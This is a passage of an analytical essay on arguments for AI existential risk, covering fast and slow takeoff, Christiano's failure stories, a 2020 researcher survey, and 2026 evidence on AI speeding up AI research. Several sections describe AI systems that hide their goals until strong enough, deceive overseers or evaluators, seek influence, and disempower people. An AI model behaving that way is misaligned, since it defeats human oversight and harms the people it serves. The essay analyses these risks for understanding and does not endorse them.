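- The AI makes a "treacherous turn", which means that it behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win.

Without the discontinuity, he thought, the book no longer shows that a catastrophe is likely.

The step about decisive advantage doesn't strictly need a sudden jump, since a project can also gain that advantage through smooth growth if the growth accelerates and rivals can't copy the project. But Bostrom had not shown that either condition was likely. The other two steps depend on which problems people would notice and have time to fix before AI became dangerous.

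### The brain in a box

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Garfinkel (2018) described the standard disaster story. A single system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or person. Its makers then give it a simple goal, such as producing as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. Garfinkel noted that most of the writing behind this story came before the rise of deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on data. He also thought the story had the order backwards, because in machine learning developers usually choose the feedback first, and the system becomes capable by responding to it.

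In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel called the start of this story the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In it, AI consists for years of narrow programs that don't change the world much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a system about as able as a person at nearly everything. Garfinkel distinguished this event from any intelligence explosion that might follow it. The founding texts had discussed the explosion at length, but he couldn't remember anything in *Superintelligence* that directly compared the brain in a box with a smoother path.

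Garfinkel's main alternative was "smooth expansion", in which AI can do more of the tasks that people do every year and individual systems become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems exist alongside it. Lempel suggested that the explosion might instead begin when one system contributes more to AI research than all the others together. Garfinkel replied that a large jump must already have happened for one system to be so far ahead.

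He gave a less than 10 percent chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments, though he called the number somewhat made up. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that change would eventually become radically faster than it was in 2020. But if it did, he thought there was less than a 5 percent chance that the shift would take two years or less.

A small chance of a jump can still justify a lot of work. A commenter on Adamczewski's post thought many people who worried about a jump considered it unlikely, but likely enough to prepare for. For example, if a jump has a 10 percent chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe half the time, it adds 5 percentage points to the risk.

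Garfinkel also complained that *Superintelligence* hardly discusses machine learning. As he remembered it, the chapter on giving an AI goals spends only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He considered reinforcement learning the main technique then used to build the forerunners of advanced agents.

The omission matters because, in the classic argument, making an AI intelligent and giving it good goals are separate projects, and the work on goals has to be finished by the time the AI becomes intelligent. Garfinkel thought the two projects were entangled, and gave the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its developers reward it only for removing dust, it will tear open cushions to get at the dust inside and throw away dusty valuables. The developers will notice this long before it becomes a "superintelligent dust destroyer", and nobody will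 want it in their house. To make a robot that anybody would use, they first have to find a better way to teach it what people want. On this view, developers can't get very far in building capable AI unless they also make progress on alignment.

Garfinkel himself saw a gap in this argument. A bad city plan is harder to recognise than a torn cushion. Developers might know enough about alignment to build an AI that seems to plan cities well, but not enough to notice that its plans are subtly harmful. He called this an "unhappy valley". Companies could easily remain at this stage, because they have little commercial reason to keep working on a system's goals once their customers are satisfied.

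### Learning from failures

Trial and error requires earlier systems that fail in instructive ways and enough time to learn from those failures. Garfinkel thought smooth progress would provide both. People can extrapolate a trend, as they do with the speed of computers, and prepare. He admitted that people had known about climate change for a long time without dealing with it properly, but thought they were still much better off than if the climate had changed overnight. Developers could also test safety techniques on crude systems, adjust the techniques as the systems improved, and use some AI systems to monitor others.

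But smooth progress can still leave little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson's model predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If developers need six months to build a system, find out what is wrong with it and fix it, they get eight attempts in four years. That is far better than the single attempt Yudkowsky told designers to plan for, but it isn't many for an unsolved problem.

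People may also notice a fault and not fix it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Adamczewski's post for a newsletter, wasn't satisfied with the answer that people would fix misalignment early, because the fault might be obvious but hard to correct, and a weak system with slightly wrong goals can be "aligned enough" to be useful. A commenter imagined years or even decades of worsening accidents. After each one, some countries ban the research while others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help with alignment, until one accident is too big to recover from. The commenter was fairly confident that a takeoff of 200 years would be slow enough, but less confident the faster the takeoff.

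The treacherous turn raises a harder problem, because an AI that hides its goals deprives people of the failures they would learn from. Garfinkel expected clumsy attempts at deception to come first. He mentioned a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only looked as if it was touching the object. Children also lie a great deal even though adults often catch them, and presumably they need practice to lie well. Even if 90 percent of attempts succeed, people will catch some once there are many systems. The chance that fifty independent attempts all succeed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent.

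The attempts may not be independent, though. Fifty copies of the same program will tend to succeed or fail together. An AI that understands its position may also wait until it is almost certain to get away with a lie, as Yudkowsky argued against Christiano. And developers who train away every lie they catch may be left with an AI that tells only lies they can't catch. Smooth progress makes a complete surprise much less likely if early deceivers are clumsy and varied, but it helps much less if the systems are nearly identical and patient.

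Garfinkel also objected that the treacherous turn explains why tests might not reveal that an AI wants to take over, but not why developers would have produced such an AI in the first place. This objection doesn't depend on how many deceptive AIs people catch.

### Losing control gradually

In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano told two stories to explain how things could go wrong without a sudden jump. He wrote that failure would probably not look like a malicious AI surprising its makers and quickly overpowering humanity.

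In the first scenario, AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should is much harder, because nobody can quickly test whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier for a police force than reducing actual crime, and an AI that manages the police might do it by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect.

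In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people notice these problems for a while and choose better measures. Eventually society becomes too complicated for them to understand without AI, and that AI is also pursuing something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

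In the second story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. Such a system behaves well in training because that is its best way to gain influence, so developers can't easily tell it from one that simply does what they want. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice rewards them for appearing that way. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. He found it reassuring that training changes a system in small steps, which might produce roughly the right goals before the system was sophisticated enough to pretend. But a system that became sophisticated while its goals were still slightly wrong could improve its score just as well by seeking more influence as by understanding its task better.

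These systems do useful work for years. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many systems fail at once that people can't recover, and the systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. People might also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that nobody carries it out.

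The second story still contains a treacherous turn, but it happens across an economy, and no AI has to become much stronger overnight. The systems change their behaviour because their opportunities change. Christiano also argued that small accidents might not serve as a warning. Society might not respond to the risk until it had seen a clear warning, and if people prevented small failures very successfully, there might be no medium-sized failures before the final one.

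He did think faster progress would make both problems worse, though a takeoff of several years still frightened him. If takeoff were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory before AI had spread through the economy. That makes the scenario in the founding texts an extreme case of his own.

The first story is more familiar than the second and harder to classify. Companies already lobby against the public interest, and Christiano accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Adamczewski noted that people who made such arguments didn't seem committed to calling the result an existential risk. Garfinkel was sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but he wouldn't have advised many people to change careers because of a couple of blog posts.

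### Ahead of other AIs, or ahead of people

In Bostrom's main scenario, the winning AI has to be much stronger than every other AI. Christiano's stories don't require this. In his summary of Adamczewski, Shah explained that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most intelligent agent and the next, but humans can lose control whenever the gap between AIs and humans is large enough.

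Suppose five companies sell equally capable AI systems, and a country's army, banks and power stations run on them. None of the five systems could defeat the other four. But if all five stop obeying, people have no other army to send against them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the situation to delegating all the world's work to 100 billion employees. People couldn't later undo the change, because almost everybody doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want them to.

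Yudkowsky had told Hanson much the same in 2008, so the founding authors already had an argument that didn't need a single winner, but they didn't base their case on it.

Having many AIs helps if they fail independently. If five systems each have a 20 percent chance of turning against people, the chance that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The other systems might also be able to stop one that did. But if all the companies use the same training method and it has a hidden fault, the chance of losing all five could be close to 20 percent. Whether competition protects people therefore depends more on how different the systems are, and whether some of them stay loyal, than on the number of companies.

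*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists Christiano, Yudkowsky and Bostrom among those who have spoken favourably of a related argument, in which competent AIs with the wrong goals gradually take over because they are better at getting things done. It also gives two good objections. The first is that power takes many forms, and greater competence may not overcome all of them. The second is that corporations are also more competent than individuals and don't always share their interests, yet they haven't ended human control. One difference is that corporations consist of people, who can leak documents, strike or vote for a government that regulates their employer, though that protection weakens as AI systems replace the staff.

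The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this line of thought into a complete argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in 2021. He said he was less focused than some writers on an extremely rapid increase in capabilities, recursive self-improvement, or one actor dominating the world. He also avoided the idea, found in many older arguments, of an AI that maximises a mathematical function. He concentrated on AI systems that seek power, and gave a probability for each of his premises so that a critic could say exactly which one was wrong.

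*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out most of these premises. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. Some capable, misaligned systems seek power to achieve their goals. This power-seeking grows "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers all of humanity, which is an existential catastrophe.

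Because the premise says "in aggregate", it doesn't require a single winner. A thousand AI systems that each take a little power from people can disempower humanity even if they never cooperate and none rules the others. But the premise does require the misaligned systems together to gain more power than people can take back. If failures are rare and unrelated, people may catch them one at a time.

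Kokotajlo defended the older idea of a single winner but dropped the sudden jump. He compared countries using chess-style ratings of their ability to win wars, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He imagined that the leading AI companies would "go quiet" early in a gradual takeoff, using money from investors or governments while they built up a lead. England tried and failed to keep its inventions to itself during the Industrial Revolution, but he thought that one company would leak far less than an entire economy.

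Kokotajlo cared about this because he feared that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might take over the world. He did not expect any group of humans to do so. He thought that people who had aligned their AI might decline to, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. He no longer assumed a fast takeoff, but he still ranked the dangers much as Yudkowsky had, because he trusted people who could control such an AI not to abuse it. This is evidence that the founding authors' neglect of human tyranny had other causes besides their expectations about takeoff speed.

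By the time he wrote his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in which he withdrew the main argument, he imagined a less military takeover. A corporation would gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, all with the help of advanced technology. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the corporation. He now considered a version of Christiano's second story the most plausible disaster.

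### Misuse, war and competition

Adamczewski also discussed three dangers that need neither a jump nor misaligned AI: misuse, war between great powers, and competition that destroys what people value.

Misuse requires only AI that does harmful things when people ask. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report Garfinkel co-wrote with colleagues at FHI and elsewhere, dealt with systems that already existed or might exist within a few years. It covered attacks on computers, such as automated phishing emails, physical attacks, such as those using drones, and political manipulation, such as forged videos. None of this requires anything like human-level AI. But that also limits what the report can establish, since better phishing emails don't threaten humanity's survival.

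The concern about war is that AI could upset the balance between powerful countries. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel described several ways this might happen: one country might overtake another, new weapons might favour whoever attacks first, or leaders might misjudge technology they don't yet understand. He thought such risks were plausible and important, but that too few people had studied them for anybody to know whether AI would make war more likely. Somebody concerned mainly with the distant future also has to ask whether the damage would last. Garfinkel said that a medium-sized war by historical standards might not affect later generations very much, though he admitted that this was a callous way to look at it.

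Competition can do harm even if nobody attacks anyone. AI Impacts explains that competition favours whatever behaviour survives best, which may not be what anyone wants, and that AI could intensify competition. For example, a company that waits for its managers to wake up may lose to one that lets AI make decisions overnight, which may then lose to one that lets AI make every decision. Each owner would prefer to keep some control, but those who do go out of business. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which supposedly depended on a sudden jump, had already described a much more extreme version of this process before 2019, which he called a "Disneyland without children".

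Adamczewski thought that these dangers were rarely existential in scale and that nobody had worked them out in much detail. Shah added that it wasn't clear why they were specific to AI, since any important technology can lead to war or help criminals. Both complaints were fair at the time. But the detail was missing partly because the founding authors had spent more than a decade on AI with bad goals. And some forms of misuse are specific to AI, such as a coup by a president with an AI army.

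An overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk later listed catastrophes that result from human decisions rather than from AI acting on its own. One is a war in which one or more aligned AIs cause enough destruction to drive humans extinct. Better alignment wouldn't help, because the AIs would be doing what their owners wanted.

Garfinkel treated "lock-in", in which a bad decision becomes permanent, as another case for concern. A choice about how to design or govern AI might last for centuries, as some constitutions and religions have. He was sceptical, because few such choices have lasted even hundreds of years and people could rarely have predicted which would turn out well. That is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary AI law passed today will shape the distant future. It applies less well to a ruler with AI police, who could enforce his choice in a way the founders of a religion could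 not.

### What researchers believed in 2020

By then the field had many arguments and no agreement about which were best. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and published the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 researchers at organisations including FHI and MIRI, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else.

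| Scenario | What happens | Very fast rise of one AI? | Misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's second story | Several AIs seek influence and then fail catastrophically | No | Yes |
| Christiano's first story | AIs pursue what is easy to measure, and people lose some influence for good | No | Yes |
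| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that AI made possible or worse | No | No |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes a catastrophe | No | No |

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. The means were 15 to 18 percent for each of the five and 25 percent for the rest. War and misuse therefore received roughly 30 percent between them, far more than their share of space in *Superintelligence*. These figures suggest that the main scenario in the founding texts was only one danger among several.

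Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the averages were similar. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, and 64 percent of respondents gave at least three of the options 10 percent or less. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 percent. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (an answer chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

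The survey also found that 69 percent of respondents gave the "Superintelligence" scenario a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field. This doesn't prove that they had stopped believing in a fast takeoff. Respondents had to divide a fixed total among the scenarios, so someone who became convinced that war was more likely would have to lower the probability of something else. The field had not abandoned its old concern about misaligned AI, since the median respondent still gave the three scenarios involving it a combined 50 percent.

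In his 2018 talk Garfinkel warned against "justification drift", in which a community's reasons for being interested in a subject change but its level of interest doesn't. He thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. The survey results fit that description, but they also fit a field that had noticed weaknesses in its first argument and found other arguments. A commenter on Adamczewski's post suggested another explanation, that some people in 2010 must already have thought bad people using AI were the main danger, and by 2019 more of them belonged to the community.

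*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* has other limits. Its respondents worked on AI risk, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed. Its definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. A commenter pointed out that it technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if somebody had built it in time, and the researchers who ran the survey agreed that they should have been clearer. For the question of human tyranny, a bigger problem is that "misuse" covers both a sect that releases a pathogen and a president who makes himself permanent dictator, so the results can't show how seriously researchers took power concentration.

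No newer survey seems to have asked researchers to divide a catastrophe among causes in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes earlier surveys, which had mostly asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe was at all. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a much larger later survey, which asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. A researcher might answer "job losses" because they seem certain, and still consider a coup or a rogue AI the most likely way for civilisation to end.

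## How deep learning compares with the founding predictions

Surveys show what researchers expect, and by December 2026 there was also more than a decade of deep learning to compare with what the founding authors had expected. They seldom stated what would prove them wrong, so most of the tests in this table are inferred from their scenarios.

| Claim | A hit | A miss | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
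| Progress waits on insight more than hardware | Somebody finds the right design and runs it on computers that are already cheap | Ability rises mainly with spending on computers | Mixed |
| Little changes before the decisive system | AI stays marginal, or the economy grows normally until the end | AI spreads through society first | Refuted for daily life, undecided for economic growth |
| A small project can win | A small team builds the most capable AI | Only giant companies can afford to compete | Miss so far |
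| The AI rewrites its own code | A program improves itself without help | People do nearly all the work on each new system | Partly right |
| The leader pulls far ahead | The gap between first and second keeps growing | Rivals stay level all the way to superintelligence | Miss so far, undecided for later |
| Progress accelerates once AI does AI research | Progress speeds up, and AI is the main cause | AI does much of the research and the pace stays the same | Probably a hit at one company, unclear elsewhere |

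Deep learning has clearly refuted only one of the founding predictions, that an isolated program would appear in an otherwise unchanged world. "Miss so far" is a weaker result than refutation, because years of gradual improvement and close competition are compatible with the view that the important events will happen late and quickly. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the nuclear pile also looked tame until Fermi's team pulled the rod out another twelve inches.

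### Insight and scale

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that cheaper chips alone would not solve it. Since then, developers have spent heavily on hardware. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, part of it on serving customers.

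METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is roughly the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take a person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) noted in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that time horizons and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) both grew exponentially, at constant rates, from 2019 to 2025. On this evidence alone, the Institute's claim looks wrong.

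Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence for the other side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, dated 4 December 2026. He wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a smaller number than outsiders had guessed. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

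Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same ability. If the compute in each training run also grew fourfold a year, like Anthropic's total spending, better software would account for slightly more than half of the combined growth (ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4) ≈ 0.56).

Some of the software gains come from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure the result by the "loss", or how badly the model predicts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that three versions of Claude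 Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Looking only at the size and quality of pretraining would have missed these improvements.

But insight and hardware are hard to separate. The most important new design was the Transformer, which replaced an older kind of neural network for language in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, points out that the Transformer's advantage over the older kind grows as developers scale up. It was therefore much less useful to a team with a few computers than to a company with a data centre. The Institute was right that ideas would matter a lot, but it didn't expect the best ones to depend on spending billions of dollars.

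Deep learning also partly supports each side of Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky about content and architecture. Hanson had dismissed the hope that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Language models get most of their ability from a general design and a huge amount of data, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the data is mostly human writing, so the models do inherit much of what people already know, as Hanson said AI would have to. Yudkowsky's guess that a few programmers could supply the rest was wrong.

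### The world before the decisive system

In the "brain in a box" story, AI hardly affects the world until one system can do nearly everything. That is no longer possible, because AI is already widely used. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

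Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction was narrower. He expected the economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until everybody died. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so neither his forecast nor Christiano's has failed. An industry can grow very quickly before it noticeably affects world output. For example, if AI revenue equals 0.1 percent of world output and grows eightfold, it adds at most 0.7 percent to output.

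People were also misusing AI well before any takeoff. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to better ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) notes that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI.

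Large numbers of people now have AI that can do damage and mostly does what they ask. This is strong evidence against the argument that AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable within weeks, leaving no time for misuse, but much weaker evidence that misuse will be catastrophic. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

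### Could a small project still win?

The most capable public models come from three very large companies. This counts against the Institute's hope that enough talent in one place could build the first powerful AI without much money. It is consistent with Bostrom's view, which allowed for either a large or a small winner.

The size of these companies also changes Christiano's estimate that a billion-dollar team would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing alone in late 2026, and a team with that budget would have to become only about 250 times as productive. This makes a single winner easier to imagine in one respect, though it would have thousands of employees and a government would be watching it.

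Small projects may still matter as followers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute, and found that the compute needed to match that level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, a smaller project might match it a year later with between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴.

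Kaplan's disclosure worried people who want governments to monitor large computing centres. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) feared that trailing projects too small to monitor might already be close to having dangerous abilities. Another participant replied that Kaplan had said only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even if the fear is justified, such a project would usually be reproducing what a leader had already done, which is enough for misuse but wouldn't make the small project the winner.

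### What became of the seed AI

No current system works like the seed AI in the founding texts, which would rewrite its own source code and become more intelligent as it ran. A language model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers set during training, and nobody, including the model, can simply edit them to make it more intelligent. Instead, models help build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that AI has begun to automate more of this process, and the company now publishes a measure of how much of its research AI performs.

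AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers there described "signs of life".

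So far the self-improvement loop runs through a whole company, and each turn requires experiments, data centres and a new training run. These requirements slow the loop, much as delayed neutrons kept Fermi's pile slow enough to control. Yudkowsky could fairly say that the loop he predicted is closing, while Hanson could say that it involves thousands of people and a worldwide supply of chips. The next test is whether the human share of the work falls towards zero.

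### The size of the lead

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave it a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead equals about four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

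A four-month lead is at the short end of those Bostrom found in past technology races, and the figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans about seven points, or six months of progress, so small differences between the leaders' scores may not reflect real differences in capability.

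Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the leading models. The best open-weight models come from China. Yudkowsky wrongly expected an AI's improvements to stay mostly with the AI that made them. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, without knowing how the stronger model works inside. This helps explain why no company has pulled far ahead of the others.

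Scores for released models can't rule out a hidden lead, though. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had trained but not released, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) points out that the last one scores well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI has also published results for an unreleased model from November. The two companies measure pretraining loss on different texts, so outsiders can't tell from their curves which is ahead.

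Two companies with equally good models may also differ greatly in how much they can do with them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A benchmark that gives each model the same question won't detect that difference. A company could gain a decisive advantage by running a million copies of its model on weapons or AI research while everyone else has a chatbot of similar quality.

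The record refutes the idea that one developer would be far ahead by the time AI was as capable as it is now. It can't show what will happen if one company's progress accelerates before its rivals' does, since even a short lead could then become enormous.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

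This is the best evidence so far that recursive self-improvement has begun, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and on many of the benchmarks they are already close to the maximum.

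Epoch's public numbers are consistent with the lower figure. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, a gain 1.4 times the earlier trend of 14 points a year. But two models are a poor basis for a trend, and progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR likewise thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025.

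The results still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could have seen one jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

A doubling of overall progress may require a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

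1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast given the uncertainty.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
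3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the labour has to be worth perhaps 10 times what the human staff could do alone.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12, which Cotra took as support. She concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

The second step is the weakest, because Anthropic's compute for experiments was probably not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work through ideas faster has good reason to buy more computers to test them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress takes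 7.4 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only three times as much if that compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that, in the second case, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Faster coding also doesn't speed up research to the same degree. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous and nothing else changes, they can complete at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, examined this kind of bottleneck in Anthropic's figures, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

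*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's results for thirteen models, tested on code from the company's own codebase. On a logarithmic measure of prediction error, the models improved by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Capability scores showed no comparable acceleration, so the change doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more useful seven times as fast. Researchers don't agree on why the two measures differ.

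Google DeepMind's result differed from Anthropic's. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its code. It based this on its internal capability index, which had kept rising at a steady rate. According to Decrypt, the company attributed its unusually good Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International. He may have meant only that AI helps a lot, which doesn't contradict the October report. Unless he publishes numbers, the measured result should count for more than his remark.

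The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. All of its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast provides little independent confirmation of METR's findings.

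Given these results, the founding authors were probably right that AI would speed up AI research, but the results don't show a takeoff of hours or days. If a company makes two years of progress in one year, its rivals and its government still have a year to react.

### Can software improve without more hardware?

Whether the acceleration continues depends on what happens when AI does all the research. Recent models ask whether there could then be a software-only explosion, in which AI improves its algorithms so quickly that the supply of chips hardly matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the answer in many of these models depends on a number *r*:

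*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the supply of research grows in proportion to the efficiency of its software. When efficiency doubles, research effort doubles too, but the next doubling is harder. The parameter *r*, which plays the same part as *k* in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, compares the extra effort with the added difficulty. If *r* is above 1, the effort outweighs the difficulty and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

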